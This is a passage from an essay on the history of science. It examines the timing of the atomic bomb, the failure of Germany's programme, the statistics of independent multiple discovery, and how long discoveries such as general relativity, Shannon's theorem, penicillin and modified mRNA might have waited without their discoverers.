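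Still, construction took about two and a half years, even with nearly unlimited money. Groves and his colleagues didn't know which kind of plant would work, so they spent more money to save time by building several kinds at once. When Bush asked for final approval in December 1942, he forecast that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 and probably no earlier, and the first test came sixteen days after that period ended.

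Suppose physicists had known in December 1938 everything they knew by July 1941, and that deciding to build the bomb and building it had still taken as long as they did. The test would have come around the end of 1942. But the United States was at peace until December 1941, and Roosevelt would probably not have spent $2 billion on a weapon for a war he was not fighting. Some of the time saved by faster research would have been lost waiting for a government to want the bomb.

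### Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan

Britain had the best understanding of the bomb in 1941. When Roosevelt proposed working together that August, Churchill replied without enthusiasm because, according to the Nuclear Museum, he preferred to keep the more advanced British project separate. Within a year the project, code-named Tube Alloys, had stalled. The minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, warned Churchill that wartime Britain could not build the plants. According to Brown's *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, the country lacked the steel and skilled men even for a pilot plant, and Anderson worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Britain gave up the lead and sent its scientists to work in America.

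Soviet physicists had also thought of a uranium-235 bomb by 1941, but they dispersed to other war work after Germany invaded that June. In April 1942 one of them, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin asking for a bomb programme. He complained that the main objection he met was that success would be too good to be true. Stalin approved a small project later that year, partly because spies had reported on the British and American work. It remained a laboratory effort until the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin made it one of the country's top priorities.

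Japan's physicists understood fission and had built several cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator. The army paid for a small project in Tokyo under Yoshio Nishina, which tried to separate uranium by thermal diffusion, and the navy supported another in Kyoto. In 1943 a committee advising the navy concluded that a bomb was possible but that even the United States would probably not finish one during the war. The research never got past the laboratory, and Gosling writes that it could not keep a high priority as materials ran short.

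### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Germany had a head start from Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, and its army had organised uranium research by September 1939. Yet *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the whole wartime budget for the uranium work at around 10 million marks. The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion, two hundred times as much. In June 1942 the physicists gave Albert Speer, the armaments minister, the impression that a bomb would not be ready in time. He put the effort into the rocket instead, and the uranium work continued only as research.

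Much of the evidence about why this happened comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. Walker writes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that the scientists did not at first believe the news of Hiroshima. They then offered one another conflicting explanations for why they hadn't built a bomb themselves.

One explanation for Germany's failure to build a bomb is that it could not spare the resources. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, said that in the spring of 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men. Popp and colleagues agree that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. Germany generated about 85 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1943, while the United States averaged around 270 billion a year.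 By the end of the war, Oak Ridge alone was using close to 1% of the American supply.

They think Germany might have been able to build a few plutonium bombs, since Hanford cost only about half as much as the V-2. The German government found the money and labour for the rocket, including some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died. But they estimate that to have a plutonium bomb ready in 1944, Germany would have had to start by about mid-1940, which seems close to impossible. German scientists had the idea of using plutonium only in July 1940, and nobody showed that plutonium could undergo fission until March 1941, so the government would have had to start spending on an industrial scale based on an untested guess.

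Another explanation, which Heisenberg gave in Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*, is that Germany's leaders expected to win soon, even in 1942, and forbade major projects that promised no quick returns. The timing fits this explanation. Germany had little need for a new weapon while it was winning, and when the war turned against it in early 1942, the army wanted weapons it could use at once and gave up control of the uranium project.

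The German scientists may also have misunderstood the bomb itself. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg doubted that the Americans could have separated tons of uranium-235. Hahn reminded him that he had once said a bomb would need very little. More than a week later, Heisenberg produced a better but still inaccurate calculation. Popp and colleagues conclude that the Germans never understood the bomb as well as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940, and that nobody asked them for a calculation on which a government could base a decision. In their view, the German bomb programme never started, so it cannot be said to have failed. Walker thinks much of the confusion at Farm Hall came from the scientists' lack of information and their wish to believe that the Americans had not completely outdone them. Both could be true, but if Heisenberg had done the calculation carefully in 1941, he would probably have remembered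 whether the answer was kilograms or tons.

The most flattering explanation is that the physicists didn't want to succeed. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's colleague, proposed it at Farm Hall soon after the news. Hahn immediately said he didn't believe it, and the physicist Erich Bagge later called it absurd for Weizsäcker to say this for all of them. Defenders of the idea sometimes cite Heisenberg and Weizsäcker's 1941 visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen, which was supposedly meant to prevent anyone from building the bomb. Walker argues that Heisenberg wanted to learn how far the Americans had got, because he was afraid of their bombs falling on Germany.

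Historians still disagree about how hard the Germans tried. Walker concludes that they made as much progress as they could with what they had, while Popp and colleagues sharply reject this. Speer, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, recalled after the war that "the physicists themselves didn't want to put much into it", but by then he too had reasons to shift responsibility. Even if Speer was right, the physicists may have put little into the project because they expected it to fail, without having any moral objection.

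The Nazi government had driven many of its best physicists abroad, including Peierls and Frisch, so it had fewer people who might have done the decisive calculation. Allied attacks on the heavy water supply and air raids on German industry slowed work on the reactor, but most of this damage came after the government had decided against a large programme.

These explanations probably apply to different years. Until early 1942, Germany lacked both a convincing calculation and a reason to want one. After that it was too late, whatever the physicists knew or wanted. The Americans, with a richer economy that nobody was bombing, needed almost three years from the founding of the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to build a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945.

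### The countries that built the bomb later

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, Britain on 3 October 1952, France on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964. All four knew from the American bombs that one would work. Flyorov's critics could no longer argue that the physics would be unfavourable, and governments could approve the expense without trusting a physicist's estimate.

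Soviet spies also supplied details. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British project who went on to Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb so fully that the first Soviet weapon closely copied it. Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, estimates that espionage probably saved the Soviet Union about two years. The country still had to build an industry, and Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, a share of the population similar to that in the American project.

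The countries that built a bomb after the United States give some idea of how long it takes when the main ideas are already known. The Soviet Union took four years from when Stalin gave the project priority. Britain took nearly six years from its decision in January 1947, although British scientists had worked throughout the American project. China took almost ten years from its decision in January 1955. All were slower than the Americans, who took two and a half years from Roosevelt's final approval, even though much of the physics and engineering was still unsettled at that point. The comparison is rough, because the later countries were poorer and, except perhaps for the Soviet Union, in less of a hurry. But it suggests that once a government had decided to build a bomb, money and industry affected the date more than further ideas did.

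### Did industry or scientists decide the outcome?

On one reading, the ideas were common and industrial capacity decided who got the bomb. Britain is the best evidence. The British had the crucial calculation before anyone else and a prime minister who supported the work, but they could not build even a pilot plant. In *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*, Lisa Jardine describes the history as fragmented and international, and says it is unclear whether any one nation deserves the credit or blame. She notes that the British passed their work to the United States because the Americans had more manpower and money.

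On the other reading, a few scientists decided when a government would use the capacity it had. The United States is the best evidence for this. It had the steel, electricity and engineers in 1940, and the project cost less than 1% of what the country spent on the war. Yet in February 1940 the government gave the physicists only $6,000. Two National Academy of Sciences reports, in May and July 1941, recommended more research but did not promise a bomb soon. The Academy's reviewers were able, and consulting more people like them would probably have produced more reports like these. The British committee changed Bush's mind because it had a specific calculation and a plan for a factory.

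Industrial capacity largely explains why the first bomb was American and not British. It cannot explain why the Americans started in 1942 instead of 1940 or 1944, because their capacity was ample throughout. Scientific advice explains much more of the timing, but so do Pearl Harbor and the fear of a German bomb. Walker finds it hard to imagine the American government investing so much without credible reports of a German project, and he doubts that there would have been a bomb in the summer of 1945 without that threat. If he is right, the refugee physicists' warning about a German bomb was one of their most important contributions, even though Germany was not building one.

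## How often do several people make the same discovery?

Several of the ideas that led to the atomic bomb had a second discoverer soon after the first. Laboratories in New York and Paris measured the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, and German scientists thought of using plutonium about two months after Louis Turner did. But nuclear physics in 1939 may not be typical, because many able people had just learned of fission and could all see why it mattered. If most discoveries have a second discoverer that close, losing any one scientist delays them very little, but if most have none, the loss may delay that scientist's discoveries by decades.

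### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The best-known examples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office on the same day in 1876. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) adds the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that Jakob Bernoulli found in Switzerland and Seki Takakazu found in Japan. Scholars who examined possible links between the two countries judged the discoveries independent.

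The American sociologist Robert Merton took the idea furthest. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) counts 264 multiples in his 1961 collection. Merton thought that singletons, discoveries made only once, were the cases that needed explaining, rather than multiples, because "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

Merton had some reason for his hypothesis, since rivals usually give up once a result is in print. When a discoverer doesn't publish, rivals keep working. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many of his results unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries. But almost nothing could count against the hypothesis, because whenever a discovery has only one known discoverer, Merton could reply that the others gave up.

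Merton was careful about calling discoveries "inevitable". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Suppose fifty chemists work on a problem and two solve it. The second success makes the first chemist look unnecessary, but if only five had tried, perhaps none would have succeeded. Merton therefore warned funders against trying to avoid "wasteful duplication" by giving only one grant per problem.

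He also thought repeated discoveries could be useful because science often overlooks the first one. *Re-inventing Willis* gives an example from the mathematics of branching processes, in which each item produces a random number of others, as neutrons do in a chain reaction. Mathematicians first worked out the theory in the 1840s, and at least six other groups rediscovered it over the next century. One group was David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam, who needed it at Los Alamos in 1944.

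Merton still believed that great scientists make a difference. He thought other people would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them, each contributing a little. If he is right, enough ordinary researchers can replace a genius, which is close to what people assume when they expect millions of AI researchers to transform science. Part of his evidence is that undoubted geniuses made many discoveries that other people also made independently. But Leibniz and Wallace, who matched discoveries by Newton and Darwin, were not ordinary researchers.

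Two discoverers can also be less independent than they look. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus, as *Progression of the Inevitable* notes. Neither copied the other, but without that book both might have reached the theory later. Wallace's work is therefore good evidence that someone could have replaced Darwin, but weaker evidence that the theory was bound to appear in the 1850s.

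### What chance alone would produce

In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied that chance could produce lists like Merton's even if no discovery were inevitable. Think of every discovery that scientists could make in some period, and suppose that many people each have a small, independent chance of making any given one. The number of people who make it then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If μ is the average number of discoverers for each possible discovery, the probability that exactly k people make it is:

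P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. If μ is 1, 37% of the possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two, 6% have three and about 2% have four or more. A historian who collected the multiples would have a long list, mostly of pairs.

In this model, singletons outnumber multiples by 37 to 26 even though every discovery was equally easy to make, so singletons need no special explanation. Discoveries are also far from inevitable in the model, because scientists miss more than a third of those they could have made in the period.

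The formula also gives a rough idea of what extra researchers would add. If twice as many people searched in the same way, μ would rise from 1 to 2, and the share of possible discoveries that somebody makes would rise from 63% to 86%. If μ started at 0.05, doubling the number of researchers would raise the share from 4.9% to 9.5%, or nearly twice as many discoveries. Extra researchers therefore add more where multiples are rare, because most of what they find there is new rather than a repeat of someone else's discovery.

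Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because the lists leave out discoveries made only once. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would be about 15% of 1,000 discoveries, but only about 0.15% of 100,000. Simonton gathered 1,434 cases over a decade, according to Li and colleagues, but a longer list has the same problem.

In principle, a historian could get round this by counting triplets and pairs. The Poisson formula predicts that the ratio of triplets to pairs is μ/3, so the counts would give an estimate of μ and therefore of the number of singletons. But a discovery with three claimants is probably easier to notice than one with two, which would make the estimate of μ too high and the estimated number of singletons too low. The method also assumes that μ is the same for every discovery. Li and colleagues find that in both Merton's and Simonton's lists, more discoveries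 have a large number of discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. The most likely reason is that some ideas attract far more people than others.

### Rates in ordinary research

To measure how often several people independently make the same discovery, researchers have to choose a set of discoveries without knowing which ones were made more than once. The economist Matt Clancy collects several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*

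In a 1966 survey, published in 1974, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Over their careers, 63% said this had happened at least once, and 16% said it had happened more than once. On their current project, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. The true risk may have been higher, because scientists who had lost a race and dropped the project would no longer have called it current.

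Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. These biologists deposit nearly all their results in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database that usually keeps them confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could use it to see when two teams had independently finished work on closely related proteins, which happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. This figure is probably the best of these estimates, because the database includes the losing team's work and covers almost the whole field. It still misses teams that heard about a rival's result and gave up before depositing their own.

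Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to papers on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in later years, 197 (5.6%) entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers may have had the same author, so Clancy guesses the rate of independent introduction is nearer 2–3%. Most of these words came from other fields where the concept already existed, so introducing one was usually a smaller step than making a new discovery.

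Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later papers often cite side by side in the same bracket, because such pairs probably report the same finding. He identified 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database with 29.3 million biomedical papers. The number of pairs is less than 0.04% of the number of papers, but most papers could not have qualified. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and Bikard also needed the full text of at least three papers that cited both. If only a tenth of the papers in PubMed could have qualified, the rate would be about 0.4%.

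The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, which equals about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed over about the same period. This figure could be much too low, because inventors who learned that someone else had already applied might never have filed.

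Clancy also estimates how often people reinvent something that already has a patent. Of 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later used about 14% to reject someone else's application as not new. Many applicants can save a rejected application by narrowing it. Clancy calculates that at most 57% of these rejections ended the application, which leaves about 8% of patents reinvented in a decade, or 0.8% a year. He doesn't put much weight on this figure. Some rejected applicants may have copied the patented invention, and other people might have reinvented one if they hadn't found it in the records first.

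### Major inventions

Brian Potter (2025) reached a very different answer in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an essay for his newsletter Construction Physics. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found some parallel effort for 105 of them (55%), including 72 (38%) where more than one person had succeeded or come close. Neither share varied much between types of invention, such as electrical and chemical ones. The share with any parallel effort also stayed about the same over time, though parallel successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century.

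The higher count includes people who only described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, although the materials of the time were almost certainly too poor for anyone to build it. Bell Labs learned of his patent when it applied for its own in 1948. The count also includes serious attempts that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald, for example, tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, an approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. Potter tried to exclude imitations, such as the vulcanised rubber of Thomas Hancock, who apparently began working on it only after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

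Much of the difference between Hill and Stein's 2.9% and Potter's 38% probably comes from how important the discoveries were. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would receive, using only facts that scientists could have known before they started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams, and the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others.

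Some of the difference comes from what each study counts. Hill and Stein count only cases where two teams both finished their work before either result became public, while Potter accepts rivals who worked decades apart. The longer window matters because even at a rate of 2–3% a year, between a third and a half of all ideas would have a second discoverer within 20 years if nobody heard about the first. Potter's inventions are also broader than a single protein or patent. He counts the steam turbine as a multiple because Carl Gustaf de Laval invented one in 1882 and Charles Parsons in 1884, though the two were of different types. A patent examiner might well have treated them as separate inventions.

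Potter's sample also favours multiples because every invention in it is famous. Historians have spent a long time searching for forgotten rivals to Edison, but nobody does the same for the average patent. Potter would like to see a count for less prominent inventions but thinks it would be hard because few people write about them.

### Breakthroughs in citation data

Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's claim on scientific breakthroughs without having to identify each multiple by hand. They used the *disruption index*, which measures how far a paper has replaced the work it built on. The index sorts later papers into three groups and is defined as:

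D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but nothing from its reference list, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only something from the list. If these are 50, 10 and 40, then D is (50 − 10) / 100, or 0.4. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means later researchers mostly stopped citing the older work.

From more than 40 million journal articles, Li and colleagues selected 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They grouped papers that shared the same most-cited reference, reasoning that papers that displace the same predecessor do the same job. There were more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton was wrong about the mathematics but right that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

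The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because two papers can displace the same earlier paper with different discoveries. For example, one paper could make an old account of stomach ulcers obsolete by identifying a bacterium, and another could do so by introducing a new drug. If the first paper had never appeared, the second would not have identified the bacterium. Li and colleagues show that highly disruptive papers belong to the same field as their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. This makes it more likely that the papers address related problems, but a field such as molecular biology contains many discoveries.

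One of Li and colleagues' examples is also doubtful. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Li and colleagues count a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, from the same issue of *Nature*, as an independent proposal of the double helix. But Watson and Crick had used some of Franklin's data, so the two papers were not independent. We also can't tell from the sizes of the groups what share of breakthroughs had only one discoverer, since Merton's and Simonton's lists have the same long tail even though they leave out singletons.

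*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the disruption index can be unreliable when two teams make the same discovery. Later papers tend to cite both teams' papers. If one of the two also cites the other, the calculation of its D counts those later papers in Nⱼ instead of Nᵢ. In the extreme case, that single citation can change D from 1 to −1.

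This happened to some of the best-known multiples in physics. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/psi meson, and cited each other's papers. The two papers score −0.11 and −0.64, but without those citations they would score 0.085 and 0.80. In 1964, Peter Higgs published an explanation of why particles have mass and cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had independently arrived at the same idea. His paper scores −0.27 and theirs scores 0.15. With their actual scores, none of the four papers would pass Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.2. Their method can therefore miss true multiples, in addition to grouping papers that report different discoveries.

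Kim and colleagues developed another way to find multiples. They trained a model on the whole citation network to place each paper according to the later research that drew on it, then looked for the closest pairs from the same year. They found 18,417 candidate pairs among physics papers. They checked the 80 non-review papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations, and found that 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries. Another 30 were cases in which the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. The method seems good at finding multiples, but 34 out of 80 doesn't estimate how common they are in physics, because the sample included only papers that closely resembled another.

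### How long would the next discoverer take?

To estimate how long the world would have waited for a discovery, we need the *rediscovery rate*, the chance per year that someone else would make the discovery if its discoverer had not. The share of discoveries that are multiples does not directly give the length of the wait. Clancy estimates the rediscovery rate by imagining a researcher whose project takes a year and who has a 2–3% chance of being beaten in that time. If she drops the project and the yearly chance stays constant at r, the probability that nobody has made the discovery after n years is (1 − r)^n. Over 20 years this is 0.98^20, or 67%, at a rate of 2%, and 0.97^20, or 54%, at 3%.

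The median wait is the time by which the idea has a 50% chance of having been found. It equals ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Basis | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Upper estimate from rejected patent applications | 85% | 86 years |
| 2% | Lower estimate for scientific papers | 67% | 34 years |
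| 3% | Higher estimate for scientific papers | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | Clancy's illustration for an important idea | 12% | 7 years |

The 10% figure matters most for transformative technologies, but nobody has measured it. Clancy chose it to show how much the answer changes if important ideas attract more people. The figures for ordinary papers are also uncertain, since they assume that a project takes one year. If it took two, the 2–3% risk would be spread over two years, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years would rise to 74–82%, and the median waits would double.

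The assumption that the rate stays constant is also doubtful. An idea can suddenly become much easier to find. Szilard and Landau thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before the discovery of fission, but three more physicists thought of it within about a week of the news. The rate can also fall as a field moves on to other questions. When war or politics cuts scientists off from one another, the two sides may gradually turn to different problems.

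Even if each idea's yearly chance of being found stayed constant, the average among unfound ideas would fall because people find the easy ones first. Suppose half of all ideas have a 10% chance of being found each year and half have a 1% chance, for an average of 5.5%. If every idea had a constant 5.5% chance, 32% would remain unfound after 20 years. With the mixture, 47% would remain, and because most of these would be difficult, their average chance would be only about 2%. A researcher who extrapolated from the first few years would expect the remaining ideas to be found much sooner than they would be.

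The rate also depends on how many people are looking. If there were ten times as many researchers, each with the same chance of finding an idea, a yearly rate of 3% would rise to about 26%, and the median wait would fall from 23 years to a little over two. This supports the view that AI could bring many discoveries forward, but only those that needed nothing more than someone to think of them. Lilienfeld's transistor also needed better materials, which ten more people with the same idea would not have supplied.

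Important ideas are not always rediscovered quickly either, because other people first have to recognise that they are important. Few physicists in 1940 saw a reason to attempt Frisch and Peierls's calculation for a uranium-235 bomb, and the Americans went about two years without considering the approach. If each idea had a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, 81% would still not have been rediscovered after two years, so a gap that long would not be surprising.

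## Which discoveries would have waited longest without their discoverer?

Some important ideas might have waited decades for a second discoverer, but scholars disagree about how many. Like Merton, Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that new ideas are usually "in the air" and that several inventors are likely to reach them. People who think some individuals were irreplaceable usually cite Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity as a counterexample.

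### Signs of a long wait

A discovery with no known rivals may have been far ahead of its time, or its rivals may have gone unrecorded. One clue is how long the necessary knowledge and materials had been available. If nobody had used them for fifty years, there is little reason to think somebody was about to. The best evidence is a later discovery by someone who did not know of the first, because the interval between them shows roughly how long the world took without the first discoverer's help.

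Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, published his experiments on peas in 1866. He had found that traits pass from parents to offspring in regular ratios, which implied separate units of inheritance, now called genes. Hardly anyone saw why this mattered. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported similar results, and the modern study of heredity began with their reports. Mendel was 34 years ahead, but he probably brought genetics forward by very little, because biologists did not build on his work in the meantime.

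Since almost nobody used Mendel's work between 1866 and 1900, those 34 years are a rough measure of how long biologists took to reach the same results without him. If they had understood his work at once, he might have brought genetics forward by up to 34 years. But they knew little about chromosomes in 1866, which may be one reason they didn't understand it.

Inventors can neglect their own work too. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, Pievani describes how the French chemist Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask in the early 1900s and found that a dried film of collodion, a kind of varnish, held the broken pieces together. He had invented shatterproof glass, but he put it away in a cupboard.

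### General relativity

By 1908 Einstein had most of what he needed for a new theory of gravity. In 1905 he had published special relativity, which covers space, time and motion but not gravity, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century. In November 1915 he finished general relativity, in which matter curves space and time.

The mathematician David Hilbert presented his version of the equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented his. But we can't use Hilbert's work to judge what would have happened without Einstein, because he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. He was also probably a less close rival than the dates suggest. Historians have found printer's proofs of his paper, stamped 6 December, and *The Relativity of Discovery* describes substantial differences between these and the published version.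 According to *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023), Hilbert revised his paper after reading Einstein's final equations.

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström is a better guide to what would have happened without Einstein, because he was working on a different theory. His described gravity with one quantity at each point in space, while Einstein's needed ten. Pitts (2017), in *Progress and Gravity*, argues that physicists had good reason to prefer Nordström's simpler theory until the evidence came in. Einstein's theory explained why Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Nordström's did not, although a supporter could have blamed unseen matter near the Sun. In 1919 astronomers observed that the Sun bends starlight, which Nordström's theory ruled out. Without Einstein, they might not have looked so soon, because he had been urging them to measure this since 1913.

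Giulini and Straumann (2006), in *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*, ask what would have happened if Einstein had left physics in 1912. They think others would have found general relativity, but much later and by a route that did not start from geometry. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli, while studying the equations that different kinds of particle could obey, wrote down one that matches Einstein's theory for weak gravity. Suraj Gupta and Robert Kraichnan published attempts to reach the full theory this way in the mid-1950s. Pitts quotes the physicist Hans Ohanian's estimate that others would have found the theory "some twenty years later", by much the same route.

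Twenty years looks a little short, because even the 1939 equation came 24 years after Einstein's, and these physicists knew what they were aiming for. But they had no reason to hurry towards a theory that already existed, and *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability* (2016) describes general relativity as a backwater between the 1920s and the 1950s. A reasonable estimate seems to be 20 to 40 years, longer than the wait for any idea behind the atomic bomb.

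Yet this long lead had little effect on technology. Satellite navigation depends on general relativity because clocks in orbit run at a different rate from clocks on the ground, but engineers did not build such systems until decades after the theory was published. If physicists had found the theory in 1955, navigation satellites would probably have arrived when they did.

### Information theory

In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out how much information a noisy channel such as a telephone line can carry. For the most common kind of noise, the limit is:

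C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, W is the range of frequencies the channel carries, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. A line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

Many people were working toward the results Claude Shannon published in 1948. His paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, names earlier papers by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley as its basis. According to *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, Hartley argued in 1928 that the number of signal levels a receiver can tell apart depends on the signal's range and the receiver's precision. *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* (Varshney, 2004) lists seven researchers, including Shannon, who saw by the late 1940s that engineers needed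 a theory linking speed, noise and reliability. At least seven other authors derived very similar formulas in 1948, the first published by the French engineer Jacques Laplume, according to Carmin.tv's *Shannon 100*, a summary of a talk by the engineer Olivier Rioul.

Without Shannon, the formula would have appeared at almost the same time, although I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology* reports that some of the rival versions were inaccurate and others drew on his earlier work. More surprisingly, Shannon also proved that a suitable code can make errors as rare as you like at any speed below the limit it sets. This theorem would probably have taken longer to appear without him, perhaps between two and ten years, though nobody can check.

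Shannon did not say how to build such a code. Engineers used less efficient ones for decades and came close to his limit only with turbo codes, which Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima developed in 1991. Shannon may have shortened the search by showing that such codes existed, but engineers still spent most of the 43 years looking for one.

### Penicillin and ammonia

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould on one of his dishes was killing bacteria, and published the finding the following year. He called the active substance penicillin but could not purify it. Some chemists also tried but gave up. In 1939 a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem. In May 1940 they infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four, and the four untreated mice were dead by the next morning.

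Their first patient, a policeman called Albert Alexander, began to recover in February 1941, but died after the penicillin ran out. American laboratories and drug companies found more productive moulds and learned to grow them in large tanks, and by 1944 were making enough for the Allied armies.

Eleven years passed between Fleming's paper on penicillin and the Oxford team's tests in mice, although most of the chemistry that Oxford used was available by the early 1930s. Until then, no team had thought the work worth doing. Without Florey and Chain, the drug might have arrived two to five years later, but probably not much later than that, because others were by then finding useful substances in microbes. René Dubos isolated one from soil bacteria in 1939, and Albert Schatz, in Selman Waksman's laboratory, found streptomycin in 1943.

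Chemists could see that an industrial process for ammonia would be valuable. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of nitrogen fertiliser, and several chemists set out to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Wilhelm Ostwald thought he had succeeded in 1900, but Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German company BASF, found that the ammonia came from an impurity in Ostwald's iron. In France, Henry Le Chatelier gave up after an explosion in 1901. Walther Nernst made some ammonia under pressure in Berlin by 1907 but did not develop a process. Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol demonstrated a working apparatus to BASF in July 1909. With so many rivals, somebody else would probably have built one within five years.

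Bosch needed four years to turn Haber's tabletop apparatus for making ammonia into a factory, which opened at Oppau in 1913. Hydrogen made his steel vessels brittle until they burst, and his colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests to find a cheap catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. This work was harder to repeat than Haber's. The United States knew that the Germans had succeeded, but the ammonia plant it built in Alabama during the First World War never worked properly.

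### Modified messenger RNA

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. Biologists learned to make it in quantity in the laboratory in 1984, and a few hoped to use it as a medicine. But when they put it into living tissue, it triggered an immune response.

Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, published a solution in 2005. They replaced one of the four chemical letters in mRNA with a slightly different form that occurs naturally in cells, and the immune reaction largely disappeared. They later showed that cells also made more protein from the modified mRNA.

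No rival seems to have been about to publish the same thing. Chemists had known about such modified letters since the 1950s, but biologists identified some of the main sensors that cells use to detect foreign RNA only in 2004. The explanation had therefore been available for about a year when Karikó and Weissman published. Without them, the discovery might have come three to ten years later, though this is a guess.

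Even a short delay in developing modified mRNA could have mattered. BioNTech and Moderna both used it in their Covid-19 vaccines, and by 2020 each had been working on mRNA for about a decade. They also relied on fatty capsules that other scientists had developed to carry RNA into cells. CureVac used unmodified mRNA, and its first vaccine prevented about 48% of cases, compared with about 95% in the main trials of the BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. CureVac also used a smaller dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants, so the modification does not explain the whole difference.

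### An invention that came late

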